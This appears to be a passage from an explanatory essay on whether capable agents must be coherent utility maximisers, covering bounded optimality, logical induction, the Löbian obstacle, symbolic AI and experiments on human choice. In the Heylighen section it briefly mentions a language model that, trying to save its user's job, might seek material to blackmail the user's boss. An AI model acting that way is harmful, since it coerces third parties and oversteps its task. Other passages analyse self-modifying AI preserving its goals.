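Metalevel rationality accounts for limited computation by requiring a machine to decide perfectly whether to think further. That decision is itself a computation, so the machine would also have to decide perfectly how long to spend on it, and so on. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it is a condition on the whole program, and a machine can run the best program without having to work out that it is the best.

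Suppose parcels reach a sorting machine at 600 a minute. The machine earns 1 point for each parcel it sorts correctly, loses 2 for each it sorts wrongly and gets 0 for each it leaves unsorted. An exact program takes a second per parcel and never makes a mistake, so it scores 60 points a minute. A rule of thumb takes a tenth of a second and is right 90% of the time, so it scores 540 − 120 = 420. If these are the only two programs available, the rule of thumb is boundedly optimal, although it missorts 60 parcels a minute and may make the same mistakes every time. On a machine ten times as fast, the exact program would be better, because it would sort every parcel and score 600.

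More computing power can bring the best program closer to the ideal, but how close depends on the task. Sorting parcels stays equally hard as the machine gets faster, but trading gets harder if the machines it trades against are also getting faster, and an exact solution may stay out of reach.

The utility function in Russell's definition belongs to whoever scores the program. The program itself doesn't have to contain it, just as the rule of thumb for parcels contains no points. The definition fits trained AI systems quite well, because training searches for programs that score well on some measure, although it finds good programs rather than the best possible ones. Bounded optimality is a good account of what limited machines should aim at. But using it to predict what a system will do requires detailed knowledge of the machine and its environment, and it doesn't imply that the system's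 choices will satisfy the preference axioms.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Russell's notions concern action. Limited reasoners also need a standard for beliefs that allows someone to be unsure about 3,337 without counting as irrational. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed one, called logical induction, in 2016.

A hypothetical market sells tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular mathematical statement turns out to be true. The price of a ticket serves as the probability of its statement. Traders can bet against the prices as more proofs appear. A trader is any reasonably fast program with a fixed betting strategy. The prices meet the criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

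A ticket on the statement that the millionth digit of π is a 7 pays $1 if the statement is true, and the market sells similar tickets for the ten-millionth digit, the hundred-millionth, and so on. Assuming that a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who bought every ticket at 5 cents would make an average profit of about 5 cents per ticket, indefinitely. The prices must therefore rise towards 10 cents, unless some fast method can identify the 7s. This can happen long before anyone has calculated the digits, so the prices are sensible probabilities for statements that haven't yet been settled.

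Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion and proved that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its probabilities may still conflict with one another at any particular time, and the criterion puts no useful limit on how long this lasts. Logical induction shows that good reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics doesn't require omniscience. It replaces the ban on sure losses with a ban on unlimited losses to opponents with limited computing power. It applies only to beliefs and doesn't require complete preferences or a utility function.

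### The Löbian obstacle

Omohundro expected a self-modifying AI to take care to preserve its goal. The most careful agent would change itself only after proving the change was safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty such an agent would face, the Löbian obstacle, which is named after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that is cleverer but uses the same rules of proof. The agent can't check every future decision in advance, since a cleverer successor is meant to find plans that the agent hasn't thought of. So it needs a general guarantee that any plan the successor proves safe really is safe. Because they share the same rules, the agent would have to prove that its own rules of proof can be trusted.

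Löb's theorem applies to any consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if statement S is provable here, then S is true", it can also prove S. An agent that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2, so a consistent agent can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and each would be able to prove less than the one before.

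This would be a serious problem for an agent that acts only on proofs, but language models and other trained networks don't work that way. Developers use tests to decide when to replace one model with the next, and a model that helps to train its successor can use the same kind of evidence. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from being 99% confident in a successor. Logical induction also avoids the strict form of the obstacle, since Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their reasoner comes to trust its own later probabilities.

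An AI that relies on tests when it changes itself or trains a successor may still get the new system's goals wrong, as human developers may. This difficulty doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. It weakens Omohundro's prediction that self-modification will leave a system with a clear, well-protected utility function, because the system might want to preserve its goal and fail to do so.

### What competence requires

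All these models start from consistency or optimality, but some newer theorems start from competence and show what an agent must contain if it is good at many tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives goals from outside and can achieve a wide range of them. Its environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, possibly with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent is competent if it achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues don't assume any of the preference axioms.

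Anyone who can give a competent agent goals and watch what it does can provably work out approximately how its environment behaves. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's gripper works. We let the robot choose between pressing a left button, which meets the goal if at most k of its next 100 grips succeed, and pressing a right button, which meets the goal if more than k succeed. A competent robot presses the button that is more likely to meet the goal. If we repeat this for every k and the robot switches from right to left at 70, we can infer that the gripper works about 70% of the time without asking the robot for a probability.

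If P is the true chance that an action leads to a particular next state, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a 50% chance, an agent with a failure rate δ of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps must have a model accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, the allowed error falls to about 0.75 percentage points. For an event with a 1% chance, the allowed error at 101 steps is about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without knowing that some rare accident is possible. An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no model.

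In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment, and the model's average error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. This makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the gripper.

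Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent does well on average, and shows that it must also have a memory. Suppose a machine looks the same on two occasions, but its history makes it 80% likely to start on one and 20% likely on the other. An agent that remembers the history can win 80% of its bets on whether the machine will start, while one that treats the two occasions alike wins only half. Nayebi also shows that such bets don't reveal exactly how likely an agent thinks an event is, since an agent that thinks it 60% likely and one that thinks it 90% likely both bet on it. To tell them apart, one has to let them choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did to measure utility.

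None of these theorems shows that a competent agent has a utility function of its own, because they all take the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues explain that one can work out a plan from a goal and a model of the world, or a goal from an agent's behaviour and a model of the world. Their theorem shows how to work out the model from the behaviour and the goals. It assumes that the agent nearly maximises its chance of achieving each goal it receives. The agent is therefore nearly an expected utility maximiser, with a utility function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but that function changes with every new goal.

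Savage's theorem produces a utility function, but Richens and colleagues note that one can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about its environment. Their own theorem shows something about what the agent has learned, but it doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan, or therefore that it is an explicit maximiser. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

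This supports one part of the standard picture of AI risk. A system that can carry out long and varied tasks must know a good deal about how its world works, and someone could use that knowledge for harmful goals as well as harmless ones. So the system can't be reliable at long tasks in places whose workings it had no way to learn. We need separate evidence to tell whether it will pursue a stable goal of its own.

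### Laws and tools

An ideal that no real system can reach might still be useful as a measure. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, argues that probability theory and decision theory describe limits on thinking that are like the Carnot limit on heat engines. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. Nobody can build an engine that reaches this limit, but it applies to every engine, and engineers can use it to find where they are losing energy.

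He contrasts this with what he calls toolbox-thinking, which treats methods of reasoning as tools that suit some jobs and not others. The writer David Chapman defends a view of this kind in Meaningness' *Thinking about thinking*. Chapman argues that we mostly don't know how people figure things out, and that the answer won't be simple mathematics like Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. He says we can look for rules of thumb that often work in particular situations.

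Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a maze. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path, whether or not anyone knows it. Someone with a poor memory may do best to keep their left hand on the wall, even at a junction where the shortest path goes right, because changing walls once could leave them going round in circles. The left-hand rule is a tool, and comparing it with the shortest path shows how much room there is for a better one, such as a map. He accepts that people who think in laws can forget what the ideal leaves out. For example, the shortest path may have stairs, which makes it useless to someone in a wheelchair.

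The two views are compatible on this point, and Yudkowsky recommends using both. The comparison with thermodynamics works best for beliefs. No method of prediction, not even a superintelligence's, can get more than half of fair coin tosses right on average. The comparison works less well for preferences. Yudkowsky says that every kind of incoherence corresponds to a dominated strategy, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies by planning ahead. The comparison also works less well for ideal agents as a whole, because engineers can measure the two temperatures that determine the Carnot limit, but nobody knows how to choose the prior that AIXI's performance depends on.

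The toolbox view is often more useful than an ideal model for forecasting what an AI will do. The shortest path through a maze is a limit on how well any walker can do, but to predict which way a particular walker will turn at the next junction, we need to know how they navigate, such as by keeping their left hand on the wall or following a map. Similarly, to predict an AI system's decisions, we need to know what methods it uses, unless there is evidence that it comes close to the ideal in that kind of decision.

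## The record of AI built on logic

For the first few decades of AI research, many researchers tried to build intelligence out of logic. In this approach, now called symbolic AI, a program stores knowledge as statements or rules in a formal language and applies explicit rules of inference to work out what to do. Boole had believed that the laws of logic were the laws of thought. If intelligence is formal inference, a machine with enough true statements and a good inference program should be able to think about anything.

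### From theorems to common sense

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, which many historians count as the first AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The laws of logic determine which steps are valid, but not which are useful. For example, "P or Q" follows from P for any Q, so a program that drew every valid conclusion would produce endless useless ones. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from the theorem. It looked for an earlier result that would yield the theorem in one step, then for a proof of whatever was still missing. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, but it could only work on problems that someone had already written in its notation.

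John McCarthy wanted to do the same for everyday life. His 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense* describes a program that would plan a trip to the airport. Its premises include that he is at his desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that he can walk between places at home, and that he can drive between places in the county. From these the program would deduce that he can reach the airport by walking to the car and driving. The plan would fail if the keys were missing or, in an example McCarthy used later, if there were a potato in the tailpipe, and a rule could never list every such exception.

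The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s avoided much of this trouble by staying within one narrow field. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, had several hundred rules about infections, which its builders got from doctors. One rule gave evidence of strength 0.6 for a particular kind of bacterium if the organism had a certain shape, reacted in a certain way to a stain and grew without oxygen. If another rule gave evidence of strength 0.5 for the same bacterium, MYCIN combined the two strengths as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated the treatment it recommended acceptable 65% of the time. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5% on the same cases.

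McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN had no rules for what happens to a patient during treatment. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN's builders had left such rules out because they assumed a doctor would be there to consider this.

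In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the missing common sense by hand. He estimated in 1986 that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 25 million rules and facts, and more than 1,000 person-years of work had gone into it. In a well-known episode from its early years, Cyc received a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Its rules included that people have no electrical parts, and it had treated Fred and his razor as a single object, so it generated a query about whether Fred was still a person while shaving. The inference was valid, but Cyc had divided the scene into objects incorrectly. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, though it found some commercial uses.

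Symbolic programs did much better where people could state the whole problem in symbols. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about Boolean algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1930s.

### The frame problem

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another difficulty, which they named the frame problem. Suppose a robot starts with the statements that a cup is on the table, the cup is blue and the door is open, and with a rule that carrying a cup to the sink puts the cup in the sink. After carrying the cup to the sink, the robot can infer that the cup is there, but not that the cup is still blue or the door is still open, because the rule doesn't cover color or doors.

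A programmer can add that carrying a cup doesn't change its colour or close doors, but nobody can list everything else it doesn't affect, such as the chairs, the temperature of the fridge and the price of bread. Even in a small artificial world with 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the robot might need up to 100,000 statements about what doesn't change.

The obvious fix is to tell the robot that everything stays the same unless it has a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore invented logics that let a program withdraw conclusions, but these sometimes gave unexpected results. In a puzzle that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in the 1980s, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. We expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But in another possible story, the gun somehow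 becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story has one change after the loading, so a rule that prefers as little change as possible doesn't favour the right one.

Raymond Reiter found a neater solution in 1991. For each fact, the programmer writes one rule that covers every action that can change it. The door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action didn't close it. The small world now needs about 1,000 rules instead of 100,000 statements.

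This largely solves the problem for a world that someone has described completely, but a real kitchen is harder. Carrying the cup also moves the coffee inside it, and if the cup was holding down a letter, a draught may blow the letter out of the door. The robot can't check everything it knows after every action, so it needs some way to tell that the letter is relevant and the price of bread isn't.

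### Judging what is relevant

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that such difficulties came from the approach itself and that adding rules would not fix them. In one of his examples, someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, past results and jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. A rule for when allergies matter would itself need rules for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and long practice make some things in a situation stand out before formal reasoning can begin, so they never start from a neutral list of facts.

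Dreyfus was too dismissive of chess programs. He ridiculed their play in 1965, and two years later a chess program beat him. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. This doesn't refute what Dreyfus said about everyday life, because the rules of chess fix in advance what counts as a piece, a move and a win. But he had also thought that strong chess depended on the human ability to notice the promising part of the board, and Deep Blue's win showed that in chess, fast search can largely replace that ability.

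David Chapman, the defender of toolbox-thinking, worked on AI in the 1980s and makes a related argument about description. His central example, in Matuschak's notes on *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, is whether there is any water in the refrigerator. For someone who is thirsty, the answer is no, even if there is an eggplant in the refrigerator with water in its cells. The right answer depends on why the person is asking, so looking more carefully won't settle it.

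Probabilities don't help here either. If Alain has only a few fine hairs left near his ears, he is obviously bald for most purposes. Giving "Alain is bald" a probability of 73% would suggest that we were missing some fact about his head. Nor can we always treat such statements as approximations. An engineer can say that a length is correct to within 1%, but no such margin applies to a stretch of DNA that is "sort of" a gene.

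What words refer to also depends on context. To turn "my omelette is bigger" into a statement that is true whoever says it, one would have to give every omelette a number, and Chapman points out that no such numbering exists. In 1987, he and Philip Agre built Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi kept track of roles such as "the bee on the other side of this block", whichever bee that was, instead of naming each bee and recording its position. It reacted to these roles without planning ahead.

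Chapman thinks formal methods work once someone has judged what matters and how to describe it, but that no formal method can make this judgement in general. The history of symbolic AI supports the first claim well but the second less well, because it shows only that nobody managed to write the judgement down as rules. A neural network is also a program, and every step it takes is exact arithmetic. If a network can learn to judge relevance, a machine can have this ability even though nobody can write it down as rules.

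### Would a strict maximiser face the frame problem again?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that current AI got past the frame problem by no longer separating knowledge from values, and that a strict utility maximiser would bring the problem back. He uses "frame problem" more broadly than McCarthy and Hayes, to mean the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. For example, a chess game with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers.

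Animals don't search through possibilities like this. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has reasoned about poison. In Heylighen's view, such evolved values act as filters that pick out the few things worth attending to, and language models have acquired similar filters from human writing. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, because they learned what is good and what is true from the same text. If developers forced a system to consider only its utility function, it would lose the filters and have to evaluate everything. A paperclip maker trying to remove all obstacles would replace its wooden parts with metal to avoid termites, then replace the metal with concrete to avoid rust, and then have to deal with concrete rot.

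This is a good argument against a machine that examines every option, such as AIXI, but nobody expects to build one. It doesn't rule out a machine with a single goal and well-trained shortcuts. AlphaZero faces the same 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and it plays far better than any person because training taught it which moves to consider. Its training rewarded only the results of games, so its filters serve its one goal instead of competing with it. A paperclip maker would likewise need to deal only with the most likely obstacles. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world and that a single goal would make a system too rigid for an open one. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training can produce and doesn't follow from the size of the search space.

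Heylighen also claims that a language model would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory, because nothing in its training data makes that a plausible next step. Yet he accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further safety training to prevent this. Blackmail is common in human writing, so training on that writing should exclude actions people find absurd more reliably than actions they only find wrong.

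### What training on data supplied

Developers train today's language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, and then train them further on feedback and tasks, without writing rules about cups and doors. The models have much broader abilities than any expert system had. Heylighen particularly credits the attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the earlier words that bear most on what comes next. A model's answer about the cup can draw on many descriptions of people clearing tables, so it doesn't need a list of the things that stay the same. This avoids the frame problem without solving it, since nothing guarantees that the model will notice the letter under the cup.

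Learning from human text may also pass on human habits of reasoning. For example, people often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. One such argument is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers. In experiments published in 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and did better on a well-known logic puzzle when it involved a familiar situation instead of an arbitrary rule.

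A system that reasoned by formal inference would ignore the content. But the models in those experiments were far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect is now.

### Proofs first, formal checking afterwards

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, the field where one would most expect formal inference to succeed. Formal logic was important in this work, but mostly for checking proofs. The main tool is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, in very small steps, and a computer checks that each step follows.

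In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's own paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Staff steered the work by moving agents onto the problem and passing useful ideas between groups. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

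A larger release followed on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the proofs came with a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI has kept adding formal proofs.

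The rest depend on mathematicians checking them by reading, and some have already failed that check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

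Even when a Lean proof is complete, people still have to judge whether it follows the argument it was meant to formalise. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. They asked the model to turn this argument into working Lean code, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code therefore shows that the statement is true, but not that the user's argument was valid.

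Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One bound claimed in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

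A formal proof also has to prove the theorem people think it proves. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified within about a day that both the statement and the proof were correct. As well as checking the steps, they had to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof.

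Human mathematicians mostly work informally too. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. According to Quanta Magazine, all of them were minor and correctable.

Formal logic may become more important as translation into Lean improves, because models can use it to check their own work. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that people in industry are coming to see combining machine-learning insight with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. This approach is plausible for mathematics and software, where one can often state exactly what counts as success, but it is much less clear how to do that for the cholera patient or the horse race.

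### How a system is built and how it chooses

The record is strong evidence against the idea that people can produce general intelligence by writing down facts and rules of inference. It doesn't prove that this is impossible, since neural networks also disappointed people for decades, until they had enough data and computing power. But Cyc didn't improve as much, even though it had access to faster computers for more than thirty years.

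Trained systems may still choose as utility maximisers do. The preference axioms concern only choices, and a purely logical program can violate them. Suppose an expert system buys cameras by two rules. If the prices differ by less than $10, it takes the better camera, and otherwise it takes the cheaper one. It can choose between a basic camera at $100, a good one at $108 and an excellent one at $116. It chooses the good camera over the basic one, the excellent one over the good one, and the basic one over the excellent one. Each choice follows validly from the rules, but together they are circular, which violates the axioms.

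Suppose a neural network learns from examples to give each camera a single score, and always buys the one with the highest score. It can't go round in a circle like this, although nobody gave it any axioms. Developers could also train a network to imitate the expert system, including its circular choices. So we can't infer whether language models have consistent preferences from the fact that they learned from data instead of logic, and the only way to find out is to look at what they choose.

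## Evidence from people, animals and organisations

Economists and psychologists have tested people's choices against the preference axioms since the early 1950s, and biologists have run similar tests on animals. If greater capability makes an agent more coherent, more capable people should choose more consistently than less capable ones, and people should choose more consistently than birds or ants.

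### Allais's choices

The problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953 consists of two separate choices. In the first, you can have:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, you can have:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C, and no set of utilities fits both choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of v. A is worth v and B is worth 0.10 + 0.89v, so preferring A requires 0.11v to be greater than 0.10, which puts v above about 0.909. C is worth 0.11v and D is worth 0.10, so preferring D requires v to be below that same value. Caution doesn't explain the pattern, because a cautious person's high v would favour C as well as A.

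The axiom these choices break is independence, which says that mixing the same thing into two options shouldn't change which one is better. It is easiest to see if the prizes depend on drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
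| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whether you take A or B, and the same prize whether you take C or D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. So by independence, anyone who takes A should also take C.

Leonard Savage made the popular choices when he first met the problem. He then laid out the tickets in this way, decided that he really preferred C to D, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think the popular choices were a mistake. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, while someone who takes D would probably have got nothing anyway. If "nothing, after turning down a certain million" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing", the choices no longer break the axiom. But the same kind of redescription would make the traveller going round in circles consistent too, if we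 said that the traveller enjoys taxis.

### Mistakes or preferences

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect an intelligent system to repair its inconsistencies once it notices them, so it matters for AI whether most people would react as Savage did. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people problems of this kind, with imaginary prizes, and showed them arguments for and against Savage's version of the independence axiom. Most of those who had broken the axiom did not change their choices.

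Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used real money and got a result more favourable to the axioms. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of choice as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, people could have the experimenters apply it to a later choice or make that choice themselves. About 85% chose to have a typical axiom applied, and 83% did so for independence. Only about 10% did so for deliberately unreasonable opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, and those who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

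Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between an axiom they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, give up the axiom or leave both unchanged. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of 468 conflicts, gave up the axiom in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%. They changed their choices in 66% of the conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of those with independence.

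Even the 34% may overstate how many people saw a mistake. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, which concentrated on independence, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, but subjects who had endorsed its silly opposite changed their choices to fit that just as often. Some may have been going along with whatever rule was on the screen. If anything, the more careful thinkers were less attached to independence. Subjects with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the axiom (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%).

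Two studies from 2026 are less favourable to the axioms. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues dropped the silly rules, since almost anything looks sensible beside them, and let people revise all their choices, not only the inconsistent ones. Most subjects didn't violate the axioms in a way that was easy to interpret. About 70% of the violations that were easy to interpret were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choice and ended up not endorsing the axiom. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the 2022 data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people say they want to follow the axioms. They also found evidence that people regard violations of transitivity as mistakes, but no such evidence for violations of independence.

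Herweg and colleagues report that even violations of transitivity were more often intentional than mistaken, so the studies still disagree. This may be partly because Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, the better lottery pays nothing in a case where the worse one pays €30, so someone who hates regret may choose the worse one.

These experiments give more support to the idea that a reflective agent will get rid of circular preferences than to the idea that it will come to obey independence. They also show that people can agree with a rule in the abstract without wanting its results in a particular case. An AI system that could rewrite its own way of choosing might face the same conflict, and it isn't obvious that the system would follow the rule.

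### Consistency, wealth and intelligence

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured how consistent people's choices are. They asked 1,182 adults in the Netherlands to make 25 choices each. In each choice, a person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of them at random. The price of points in each account varied from one choice to the next.

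Suppose the first budget buys at most 100 points in the left account or 50 in the right, and someone puts 20 in the left and 40 in the right. The second budget buys at most 50 in the left or 100 in the right, and they put 40 in the left and 20 in the right. Each time, they could have afforded the other division with a fifth of the budget to spare. If more points are better, no ranking of the divisions can explain both choices. The person also ends up with fewer points than they could have had, since either budget could have given an even chance of 25 or 50 points instead of 20 or 40. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, while this pair of choices scores 0.80 because the conflict disappears if we shrink the budgets to 80% of their size.

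The average score was 0.881. Richer, better educated and younger people were more consistent, but only by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Households had 15% to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after Choi and colleagues adjusted for income, education and occupation. Adjusting for past income, attitudes to risk and several other factors hardly changed this. It is still a correlation, and wealthier people may score higher because they get more practice at dividing their wealth.

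The scores measure only whether a person's choices fit some complete and transitive ranking, which is less than the preference axioms require, so someone who scores 1 may still make Allais's choices. A simple rule can also produce a perfect score. A person who always spends half the budget on each account is only dividing by two, but they choose exactly as if maximising a particular utility function. A person who always puts everything in the left account also scores 1, even when the left account is more expensive.

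Choi and colleagues interpreted the link with wealth as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They gave a similar task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared the results with two years of each person's meat and vegetable purchases. People who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in their shopping. This may be partly because shopping is a messier measure. A family that buys more meat for a festival, when meat is also more expensive, looks inconsistent but may know exactly what it wants. In a second group of 302 shoppers, consistency was moderately correlated across experimental tasks that involved risk, food and giving money to others. So people may have some general ability to be consistent in experiments, but it doesn't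 reliably carry over to other settings.

Consistency isn't the same as intelligence either. Choi and colleagues had scores for 467 of their subjects on a three-question test of careful thinking. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, not 10. The correlation between scores on this test and consistency was only 0.193, though three questions give only a rough measure of ability.

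The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent decades studying this gap. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for failing to think rationally despite being intelligent enough to do so. In 2008 he and Richard West published experiments comparing university students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Both groups were about equally prone to many well-known errors, such as judging the same option differently when its wording changed and putting too much weight on money already spent. They were also about equally prone to the preference for certainty that makes A attractive in Allais's problem.

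More intelligent students did better on some other tasks, such as judging an argument's validity when its conclusion was believable but didn't follow. Stanovich and West argued that intelligence helps when people notice that their first answer conflicts with a rule they know. But many problems give no sign of one. For example, someone who sees only one wording of a question has no reason to suspect that another would have changed their answer.

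The gap is real but can be exaggerated. University students vary less in ability than the general population, so correlations with intelligence look smaller in studies of students. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, and total scores on it correlated at roughly 0.7 with cognitive ability. More intelligent people are therefore more rational on the whole, at least on tests, but this holds much less reliably for the kinds of consistency that the preference axioms describe.

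### Jays and ant colonies

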